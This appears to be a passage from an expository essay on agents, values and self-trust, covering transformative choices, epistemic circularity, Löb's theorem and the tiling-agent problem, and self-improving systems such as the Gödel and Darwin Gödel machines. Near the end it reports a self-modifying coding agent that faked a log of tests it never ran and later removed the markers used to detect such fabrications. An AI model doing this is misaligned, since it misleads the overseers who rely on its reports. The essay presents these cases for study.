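*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that the agent first infer the state of the world from its observations, then score that state. For example, Hibbard cannot see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is pleased that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid delusions about how they are.

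A simplified version of one of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent would leave the box alone. A hidden light is on or off, and has a 1% chance of switching at each step. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess matches the light. If it sees the light's previous state each time, it is right 99% of the time. If it uses the box to replace what it sees, then after *k* steps without a real observation it is right with probability

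$$\tfrac12\,(1 + 0.98^k),$$

which is about 68% after 50 steps. The box could show it a perfect score, but its model predicts that its actual score would fall, so it keeps watching the light.

Hibbard shows this for particular examples, not for all such agents. If the light followed a fixed rule that the agent had already learned, the agent would lose nothing if it stopped watching. The agent's designers also have to describe what it should value in terms that match something in the model it learns, and the description might match nothing or several things. Even a good description doesn't protect an agent from a bad model. The short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

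### Indirect evidence and independent checks

Scoring the modelled world gives an agent a reason not to deceive itself, but others can still deceive it. The nurse can't observe her friend's sincerity, so she has to rely on evidence that is more likely if he is sincere than if he is pretending. Suppose she initially thinks the two equally likely. If he would praise her work to her face 95% of the time when sincere and 90% of the time when pretending, his praise raises the probability that he is sincere only to 51%. If he would praise it behind her back 80% of the time when sincere and 20% of the time when pretending, one colleague's report that he did so raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent report raises it to 94%.

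More reports help less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that, if the friend is pretending, there is a 5% chance that all her colleagues are in on it and would report praise whatever he said. Then however many favourable reports she collects,

$$\frac{P(\text{reports}\mid\text{sincere})}{P(\text{reports}\mid\text{pretending})} \le \frac{1}{0.05} = 20.$$

Asking these colleagues can never make her more than about 95% sure that he is sincere. Also asking a second group, with its own independent 5% chance of being in on the pretence, would raise the limit to 99.75%. She would therefore gain more by finding a second group than by questioning the first again.

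A check also has to measure something closely connected to what the agent values. In Uttar Pradesh, for example, researchers had to count deaths to learn whether coaching saved lives, because they could not tell by watching the attendants work.

An agent cannot check whether a value is fulfilled if she would observe the same things whether or not it was. Nozick separates the question of whether to plug in to the experience machine from whether you can know that you are not already in it. If the machine were perfect, every test you tried would give the same result inside it as outside. The donor to the two funds is in a similar position, and can rely only on her initial beliefs or on a rule for choosing that doesn't use them. The malaria donor has more to go on, because auditors can tell her whether the nets arrived and trials can estimate how many deaths such nets prevent, though neither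 can usually identify a particular child who would have died without her donation.

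## Values that change or are not yet settled

Audits and trials can help an agent check how well a value it already holds is being served. They help less if its values are going to change, or if it has not settled what they are. Suppose the nurse is wondering whether to have a child. She loves her work and the travelling, and she suspects she would care less about both as a mother. Which plan is best by her values could depend on whether she means the values she has today, the ones she would have in ten years, or the ones she would reach by thinking everything through.

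### Choosing what one has never experienced

Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child by considering what it would be like for them. She compares a person without children to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she can't know what it is like to see red, or whether she will find it joyful or terrifying. Paul's argument runs roughly as follows:

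1. How much a person will value having a child depends largely on what it will be like for her.
2. She cannot know what it will be like until she has one.
3. So she cannot give that outcome even an approximate value.
4. Without an approximate value, she cannot compare the expected value of having a child with that of remaining childless.

The argument applies equally to people who decide against children. Someone may guess the value correctly, but Paul thinks a lucky guess doesn't make the choice rational. The max-min rule doesn't help either, because it also requires the agent to put values on the outcomes.

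Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be that person, for instance by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a child is often both. A woman who has not yet had a child cannot report the values she would gain by having one, which is a different problem from misreporting values she already holds.

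Some philosophers reject the second premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that anyone whose experience is close enough to show them what parenthood is like may already have been transformed. This reply preserves the premise, but the argument then applies to fewer people.

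The step from the second premise to the third is also open to doubt. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe. You would have reason to look, although you couldn't know what the experience would be like. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015), they add that resemblances to familiar experiences often tell people enough to estimate how desirable they would find a new one. Paul replies that someone who looks in the box is not choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like. Paul is right about that, but the nurse only wants to know which plan is best, and she can use any relevant evidence.

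### Putting probabilities on one's own values

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, sets out a reply along these lines. Expected value is a way of dealing with uncertainty, and an agent can be uncertain about its own values as well as about the world. Suppose that 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% value it at 3 and 10% value it at 10. If the nurse has no reason to think she differs from other parents, and staying childless is worth 0 to her, then

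$$EV(\text{child}) = 0.3 \times (-12) + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 10 = -0.8.$$

For a woman deciding whether to become a parent, staying childless is better in expectation, even though seven in ten parents value being parents. She can work this out without knowing what parenthood is like.

In the M-Phi blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, Pettigrew compares choosing a transformative experience to entering a room where you will either gain or lose £5. You don't know what entering is worth, but you can put a probability on each outcome. You can also often narrow the range of values the experience might have. For example, however bad Vegemite tastes, eating it will be better than severe pain.

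Small changes in the figures can change the answer. If *q* is the share of parents at −12 and the share at 10 stays at 10%, the expected value is 3.7 − 15*q*, which is positive whenever *q* is below about 25%. The nurse therefore needs to know how parents like her feel, and she may not know which parents those are. Sarah Moss argues that probabilities based on parents in general don't count as knowledge if the nurse can't rule out that the figures differ for, say, parents with similar support from family and friends, and that they then can't give her a reason to act when so much is at stake.

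Pettigrew points out that a doctor choosing a treatment that worked in 98% of trial cases faces the same difficulty, since this patient may be unlike those in the trial. The difficulty is therefore not unique to transformative experiences, but it is still real. If the nurse can say only that *q* lies between 0.2 and 0.3, having a child could be worth anything from 0.7 to −0.8, and neither choice is better across the whole range.

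Paul also objects that someone who decides by other people's figures gives up making the choice for herself and faces "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew replies that the nurse uses the figures as evidence about her own values, unlike someone who merely follows social norms. Still, people do seem to care about choosing for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which participants imagined choosing between a partner who was better on paper and one who felt right. They leaned strongly towards the one who felt right, although they had been told that the method favouring the other was accurate. An agent who values choosing in her own way could count that as one more thing at stake.

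Measuring how much someone values an outcome is also hard. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, examines a standard method that uses gambles. The method assigns 10 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. If someone thinks a third outcome is as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, its value is 7.5. Randell objects that risk can be part of what makes an experience worth having. A mountaineer would not value a climb in the same way without the danger, and Randell thinks the same may be true of becoming a teacher, which carries the risk of growing jaded. If so, the method gives the wrong values.

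### Whose values count

Even if the nurse knew exactly how she would feel as a mother, she would still have to decide how much those later feelings should count now. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He doesn't want his older self's values to count at all, so he tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

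Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* discusses a less dramatic case from the book. Fernando can join a pension scheme that will give 10% of his payments to effective charities, and he can't reverse the decision. He wants to join, but he knows that once he retires, he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets.

Pettigrew proposes that Fernando treat himself as a group of past, present and future selves, and add up their values:

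$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(x), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where *U<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the value of outcome *x* to self *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of that self. Suppose that giving is better than keeping the money by 4 for the present Fernando, and worse by 6 for the retired one. If the present self has weight *w* and the retired self has the rest, Fernando should join when 4*w* > 6(1 − *w*), which means when *w* is above 0.6.

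In setting *w*, Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), future selves deserve some weight because the choice affects them, and past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices for the present one. These duties leave "a lot of wiggle room". In the book, Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, which favours joining. Burri responds with the example of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer to give to charity when she retires. By Pettigrew's reasoning, she should buy the portraits, but Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later, morally better values.

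The selves' figures must also be on a common scale. If the retired Fernando's figures should be twice as large, the present self needs a weight above 0.75. Paul doubts that such comparisons are meaningful and objects to treating one's future self like another person.

Fernando already knows what will happen under either choice and how his present and later selves will value it, so his problem isn't a lack of information. He can say which choice is best by his present values or by his later ones. But unless something fixes how much weight each set of values gets, there is no answer to which choice is best by his values over his whole life.

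### Coming to hold a value

Paul suggests that people facing a transformative choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't help someone choose between two new lives, since both offer discovery.

The philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who are already trying to change what they value. In *Aspiration*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the economist Robin Hanson, she defines *aspiration* as the rational process, extended over time, of coming to value something new for its own sake. Someone who learns to enjoy exercise in order to be healthy is not aspiring in this sense, because she already values health. Someone who works hard for a big career she already wants is ambitious rather than aspiring.

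A student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music is aspiring. She can't yet appreciate what she hopes to find in it, so she acts on what Callard calls *proleptic reasons*, provisional reasons that point towards a value she grasps only dimly. Suppose the nurse notices that a colleague cares about how women are treated during birth, apart from whether they survive. She senses that this may be worth caring about and starts sitting with mothers to understand it. Judged only by lives saved, those hours may be wasted. She can't judge them properly by the new value either, because she doesn't yet know how much it will matter to her.

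Hanson suspects that people in such cases only discover values they already had. Someone who tries mushrooms and likes them would have liked them 12 years earlier too. Callard replies that one could equally say a geometry student finds out that she was always the sort of person who would believe the theorem, but that description leaves out the learning. If Hanson is right, the nurse may already care how women are treated, and her present plan may be failing that value. On Callard's view, she is still forming the standard by which she would judge the plan.

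Callard also thinks becoming a parent is less of a leap than Paul suggests. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason explains that prospective parents imagine parenthood, try to learn about it, and watch or spend time with children. The decision comes in the middle of a longer change. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit advised making big changes gradual and reversible where possible, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Having a child can't be done gradually, but for changes that can, this approach gives an agent evidence about its later values while it can still turn back.

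### What a fully informed self would want

Some philosophers hold that a person's true values are those she would have if she were fully informed. In an example from Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. If he knew this, he would want to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want.

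The proposal is meant to settle which of the nurse's values count, because her fully informed self would know what both motherhood and childlessness are like. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single viewpoint could hold everything this self would need to compare. Descriptions aren't enough, for the same reason that Mary's books aren't, so the informed self would have to live each life. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, her memories of the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, an Amish woman knows little about other ways to live, and someone who had already lived several of them couldn't experience her life as she does. If the informed self instead forgets each life before starting the next and gets all her memories back at the end, it is unclear why her judgement would then be fair to every life.

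Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. How information affects a person depends on her character, and a being who could take in what every possible life is like would have a character very different from the nurse's. The nurse could reasonably ask why that being's preferences should count as her own.

These objections are strongest when the choice is between whole lives that exclude each other. The nurse can compare training with ward work by doing each for a month, and doing one probably won't spoil her experience of the other.

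The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a further difficulty, which would remain even if one viewpoint could hold everything. People's values are tangled and partly inconsistent, so idealising them means deciding how to resolve the conflicts, and different procedures may give different results. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. If the nurse's idealisation includes reading it, she becomes an egoist who thinks the book opened her eyes; otherwise she remains an altruist who thinks it is a kind of brainwashing. The order in which she reads books or meets people could also change the result.

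An agent could use her present attitudes to choose a procedure for idealising her values, but those attitudes may conflict, and she might be mistaken about which procedure to trust. Or she could use the procedure that her idealised self would choose, but this is circular, because what her idealised self is like depends on the procedure. Requiring that a procedure lead people to approve of it doesn't help, because successful brainwashing could do that. She could also keep adding checks on her reasoning, and checks on those checks, but there is no obvious place to stop.

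Carlsmith allows that the procedures might converge, or at least agree on a good deal. He thinks, for example, that hardly any of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Where the procedures disagree, he holds that a person has to create her values partly by choosing. Ruth Chang similarly argues that when a person's other reasons don't settle what she should do, she can give herself a further reason by committing to one option. A nurse who commits herself to motherhood in this way may then have an answer, but committing herself to her work would have given her a different one.

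### Preferences that depend on the question

Even a simple preference can depend on how someone asks about it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

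In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic published a similar finding about choices that save lives. One road safety programme would cut deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and another would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of participants chose the first. It would cost $43 million more and save 70 more lives, so they were valuing each life at more than about $614,000. Other participants saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only about 4% of them gave figures that favoured the first programme.

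Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, rather than recalling one they already have. The preference reversals they found are well established. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the reversals would vanish with real money and better controls, but they persisted. Reversals become rarer when people repeatedly lose money because of them, and Plott later argued that practice helps people discover preferences they had all along. A related finding, that an arbitrary number can shift what people will pay for something, has held up less well. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects.

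Answers to unfamiliar questions can depend on how someone asks, but that doesn't show that people have no preferences beforehand. Jim wants tea however Pam asks him. The nurse is more likely to form her view of how many newborns' lives equal one mother's only when someone asks, because she may never have needed such a view before.

### An answer out of reach, or no single answer

Paul's argument about epistemic transformation concerns what a person can know before choosing whether to become a parent. Pettigrew points out that it leaves open whether there is already a fact about how much she would value being one. If there is, one option may be best by her values even though she can't tell which. Fernando's weights and Carlsmith's competing procedures raise the possibility that there is no single answer to find. Hájek doubts whether there are facts about what other plans would have led to.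 That is a separate problem, because an agent could know every consequence and still have values that don't settle which plan is best.

An agent may be unable to tell a value it has not yet discovered from one that is not settled. The nurse's choice between training and the ambulance depends on *w*, the number of newborns' lives that equal one mother's. Perhaps *w* is 2 and she has never worked it out, in which case the ambulance is better even if she never does. Or perhaps she answers 1 when she has to name a number and 2 when she has to choose between programmes, and neither answer is more truly hers. Training is then best by the first answer and the ambulance by the second.

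She can look for evidence of which situation she is in. If she asks herself the question in many ways, sleeps on it, talks it over and keeps coming back to about 2, she probably has a settled value. If her answers keep changing with the wording, that suggests she doesn't, though a clearer view might still emerge with practice. Further thought could be worth the effort if there is an answer to find. Otherwise, she will have to choose a weight or accept that neither plan is uniquely best.

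She can still rule out some plans. Whatever *w* is, a plan that saves only four newborns is worse than training, which saves six. So she can know that it is not the best plan, even if her values don't determine which plan is best.

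## Whether an agent can certify its own reasoning and goals

The nurse knows that saving six newborns is better than saving four because she has compared the two. If she doubts the comparison, she can go over it again, but she would be using the same judgement she is trying to check. The philosopher Thomas Reid likened this to asking a man whether he is honest, which settles nothing because a liar would also say yes.

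This is the problem of *epistemic circularity*. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could justify the claim that a source of belief is reliable. The obvious way to test eyesight, for example, is to take many beliefs people formed by sight and count how many are true, but checking those beliefs requires someone to look again.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts an example by Jonathan Vogel in which Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Whenever it reads "full", she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. After many such entries the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable. A broken gauge would have earned the same record, so she learns no more from it than the donor to the two funds learned from their identical thank-you letters. To find out whether the gauge is reliable,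 she would have to check the tank in some other way.

Alston argues that a circular argument for a source's reliability can justify its conclusion if the source is reliable and people can learn from it without first knowing that it is. He concedes that a crystal-ball gazer could defend the crystal ball in the same way. But demanding proof of reliability first seems to make all knowledge impossible. To know that a source is reliable, one must know that some of the beliefs it produces are true. That takes another reliable source, which would itself need proof, and nobody has an endless supply of sources. So the nurse may well know that her judgement is sound, but she can't use that judgement to settle a serious doubt about it.

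Rechecking one's reasoning is still worthwhile, because it can expose mistakes. Suppose the nurse's sums are wrong 10% of the time. If her errors are random slips, she will hardly ever get the same wrong answer twice, so two matching answers are very probably right. But if she has misunderstood the formula, she will get the same wrong answer every time.

### A pilot short of oxygen

An agent can also get evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong without learning where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes Aisha, a pilot who concludes from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The readings make this 99% likely, and her calculation is correct. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while people still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude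 get such calculations right only half the time.

If *r* is the chance that she has read her evidence correctly, and a misreading would mean that the evidence points just as strongly the other way, then the probability that she has enough fuel is

$$0.99\,r + 0.01\,(1-r).$$

With *r* = 0.5 this is 50%, and with *r* = 0.8 it is about 79%. Her altitude is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on how well she has reasoned rather than directly on the fuel. Fuel leaking from a wing would give anyone who knew about it reason to worry, but a colleague on the ground who had done the same calculation could ignore her altitude.

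Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that evidence that an agent's reasoning is unreliable should lower its confidence even in simple logic. In his example, you are told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and you correctly conclude that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then you learn that your coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time while feeling normal. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident, even though the argument is still in front of you and still valid. The same applies to a perfect reasoner, who could receive misleading evidence of having taken the drug. So even an agent that has a certificate and understands it perfectly can stop being justified in relying on it.

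Maria Lasonen-Aarnio disagrees. Aisha's readings support the claim that she has enough fuel, however much oxygen she has. Suppose the rule "believe what your evidence supports" had an exception for people with reason to doubt their reasoning. Aisha could then doubt whether she had applied the exception correctly, which would call for another exception, and so on. If the exceptions stop at a rule that no such doubt can override, it is unclear why the original rule couldn't be that rule. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this confidence.

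Sophie Horowitz objects that Aisha would then have to think she had reached the truth by luck. If Aisha did the same on many flights, she could also count each conclusion as correct and build up a perfect record, much as Roxanne did for her gauge.

Sherrilyn Roush treats a person's confidence like the reading of an instrument that may need correcting. Let *P(q)* be your confidence in a statement *q*, and *PR* an objective probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives her rule as

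$$P\big(q \mid P(q)=x \;\text{ and }\; PR(q \mid P(q)=x)=y\big) = y.$$

If the nurse's forecasts come true 70% of the time when she is 90% sure of them, she should lower her confidence in the next such forecast to 70%. If they come true 97% of the time, she should raise it to 97%. Roush adds in *Second guessing* (2009) that the approach gives a principled way to know when to stop doubting oneself.

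The nurse can apply this rule without finding her mistake, but she needs a record of which forecasts came true that doesn't depend on her own confidence. Few people have such a record for decisions like hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain how reliable they are on a particular question.

Christensen and Lasonen-Aarnio disagree about whether Aisha may still believe that she has enough fuel. On either view, she has good reason to land and check, because so much is at stake. She should also doubt that her reasoning was sound on either view, so neither gives her a way to certify it from the cockpit.

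### What a system of proof cannot prove about itself

An agent might hope to avoid such doubts by accepting only conclusions it can prove. Let *S* be a consistent system of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Computers can encode proofs as numbers, so *S* can express statements about its own proofs. □*P* denotes the statement "*S* proves *P*", and *S* ⊢ *P* means that *S* does prove *P*.

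The statement □*P* → *P* means "if *S* proves *P*, then *P* is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that *S* can prove this only when it can prove *P* itself:

$$\text{if } S \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \quad\text{then } S \vdash P.$$

The proof uses a technique of Kurt Gödel's to construct a self-referential sentence *L*, which amounts to "if *S* proves this sentence, then *P*". In symbols, *S* proves that *L* is equivalent to □*L* → *P*. Now suppose that *S* proves □*P* → *P*.

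1. *S* can reason about its own proofs, so it proves that if it proves *L*, it also proves □*L* → *P*.
2. *S* also proves that if it proves *L*, it proves □*L*, because a computer can check the proof of *L*.
3. Putting these together, *S* proves □*L* → □*P*.
4. By the supposition, *S* proves □*P* → *P*. So it proves □*L* → *P*.
5. But □*L* → *P* is equivalent to *L*, so *S* proves *L*.
6. Since *S* proves *L*, it also proves □*L*. By step 4, it therefore proves *P*.

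If *S* could prove that whatever it proves is true, it would prove □*P* → *P* for every *P*, including "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1, which contradicts the assumption that *S* is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

Reid's liar and his honest man both say they are honest, so asking them doesn't tell us which is which. A proof system of this kind that proved that all its own proofs were correct would be inconsistent. *S* may still be perfectly reliable, and a stronger system can sometimes prove that it is, but then we need a reason to trust the stronger system.

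### An agent that builds its successor

Löb's theorem causes trouble for an agent that acts only on proof. Let *G* be the agent's goal, and suppose the agent performs an act *b* only after proving in *S* that *b* → *G*, meaning that the act will achieve the goal. It could build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't predict what the successor will do, since the successor will face situations that the agent hasn't thought through. So it tries to approve the successor in general terms:

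1. The successor will perform *b* only if *S* proves *b* → *G*.
2. Whatever *S* proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The agent can't prove the second line. For each act, it would need to prove □(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*), and by Löb's theorem it can do this only if it can prove that the act achieves the goal. It would have to prove that every act the successor might perform, including disastrous ones, achieves the goal. It therefore can't approve a successor exactly as careful as itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this the Löbian obstacle. They call agents that would approve of highly similar successors "tiling" agents, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

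Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the same difficulty arises for an agent that learns over time, because its later self is a kind of successor. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty, since a version of Löb's theorem applies to reasoners with limited resources.

The agent can avoid the obstacle by checking each of the successor's proofs before the successor acts. A proof of *b* → *G* in *S* establishes *b* → *G* directly, so the agent doesn't need to trust *S* in general. But the agent then has to supervise every action, which defeats much of the purpose of building a faster successor.

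The agent could also give its successor a weaker system that *S* can prove reliable. That successor would have to give its own successor an even weaker one, so an agent that starts with ten levels of trust runs out after ten generations.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. An agent can also trust its future versions too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button, but can do it on any day. If it can always prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, it can put off the task every day and never press it.

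### Trusting a later choice without knowing it

Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for such agents. The simplest result assumes that the agent chooses in advance what to do in every situation, and that its success depends only on how it behaves, not on how its program is written. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without any rewriting. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

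This agent doesn't really need to trust its later self, because it has already made all its decisions. A more realistic agent decides each case as it comes, which creates coordination problems. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability *g*, pressing green has an expected value of $10*g* and pressing red $5(1 − *g*). So it should press red whenever *g* is below 1/3, even though pressing green both times would pay more. Such an agent might benefit from rewriting itself to press green both times.

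Demski and colleagues therefore add conditions that rule out such failures of coordination. Each rewrite may change only one later response. The agent must also be able to estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Under these conditions, an agent that decides case by case has no reason to rewrite itself. They accept that the conditions are strong and call their results preliminary.

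Such a theorem shows that the agent would keep its way of deciding, but not that its goals are right, since it applies equally to an agent whose designers gave it the wrong goal by mistake. Asking the agent what its goals are may not help much, because people and language models can both misreport what drives their choices.

### Proving that a change is useful, or testing it

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that doing so now has a higher expected value than continuing to search. The proof takes into account the better changes that further search might find, so it also shows that the machine has searched long enough.

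Such a proof is only as reliable as the axioms that describe the machine's hardware, surroundings and goal. The machine also faces a version of the Löbian obstacle if it considers replacing its proof searcher with a faster one that uses the same axioms, because it can't prove in general that whatever the new searcher proves will be true. In a complicated world, proofs that a change will be useful are also very hard to find, so a Gödel machine might never make a useful change.

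The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, tests changes instead. It keeps a collection of programs that use a language model to write code. It repeatedly picks one, has it modify its own code, and tries the new version on a set of programming problems. Versions that still work join the collection, even if they score worse than their parents, because they may lead to better ones later. Over 80 rounds, the best score on one set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, though only the code around the language model changed.

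A program's good score doesn't show that it will produce good descendants. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), which Schmidhuber helped to develop, therefore judges a program partly by how well its descendants do. Its developers found that a program's own score often predicted its descendants' performance poorly.

If a new version of an agent passes 300 independent tests, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because a version that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of passing them all. But this covers only situations drawn from the same source as the tests. The result is also weaker evidence if the agent tried many changes and kept the one that did best. If 100 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is more than 99%.

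A test can also measure the wrong thing. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. When the researchers had the system work on reducing such fabrications, one version got full marks by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect them. This improved its score in the same way that leaving a death out of the clinic's register would improve the nurse's score.

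### Small errors that grow

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the ability to rewrite itself does not harm an agent that chooses perfectly, foresees the effects of a change, and judges those effects by its present values. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that this ability can harm an agent whose choices can be even slightly worse than the best.

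Their agent gets a value between 0 and 1 at each step, and weights each step by a factor *γ* relative to the one before. The most it can achieve is therefore 1/(1 − *γ*). At each decision, it may choose something up to *ε* worse than the best option. After it has had *t* steps in which to rewrite itself, the value it may lose from then on, up to a constant factor, is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

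With *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.01, the most the agent could achieve is 10. The formula then gives these losses:

| Step | Possible loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 41 | 0.68 |
| 61 | 5.6 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

The loss can grow like this because the agent gives so little weight to distant steps. Suppose a change would make it useless from step 67 onwards. From step 1, this loss is only 10 × 0.9<sup>66</sup>, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent might accept the change. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would still make nearly optimal choices at step 67, but one that accepted the change no longer could.

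Tětek and colleagues found that other errors don't build up in this way. If the agent always picks what it thinks is best, but misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 0.2 out of 10, however much time passes. If its probabilities are slightly wrong instead, it can lose about 1.65, and this loss doesn't grow over time either. Such an agent never makes a change it considers worse, so its mistakes stay the same size.

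These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do so badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. Whether the loss is serious by the agent's own values also depends on whose viewpoint counts. If the agent at step 1 cares so little about step 67, it has lost almost nothing by its own standard, but the loss is enormous for anyone who shares its values and is still there at step 67. The agent has much the same problem as Fernando, who had to decide how much his retired self should count.

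### Confidence without proof

An agent can also come to trust its reasoning gradually, without proving that it is sound. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction*, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, before calculating a distant digit of π, an agent can give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10%.

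Garrabrant and colleagues use a standard based on a betting market, in which traders buy and sell bets on mathematical statements at the agent's current probabilities. They require that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one. The standard allows limited losses because a trader who has done more calculation can always win a little. If the agent kept making the same kind of mistake, some trader could exploit it forever, so an agent that meets the standard must eventually stop making it.

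They gave an algorithm that meets this standard and proved that it comes to trust itself in several ways. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it tends to give that statement at least about 90% now. It also becomes increasingly confident that its proof system has no contradiction that can be proved within a specified number of steps, even as that number grows from, say, a million to a billion. Its confidence that the system has no contradiction at all settles below 100%, because the system can't prove its own consistency.

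The logical induction algorithm gets things right in the long run, but without detecting when it has. Demski and colleagues note that its early probabilities can be almost anything, and it is far too slow for practical use. Its guarantees also apply only to beliefs, so they don't ensure that an agent using it will choose well. Demski and colleagues say that logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable version of their decision theory, and they can only conjecture which further conditions would let such an agent trust its own later choices.
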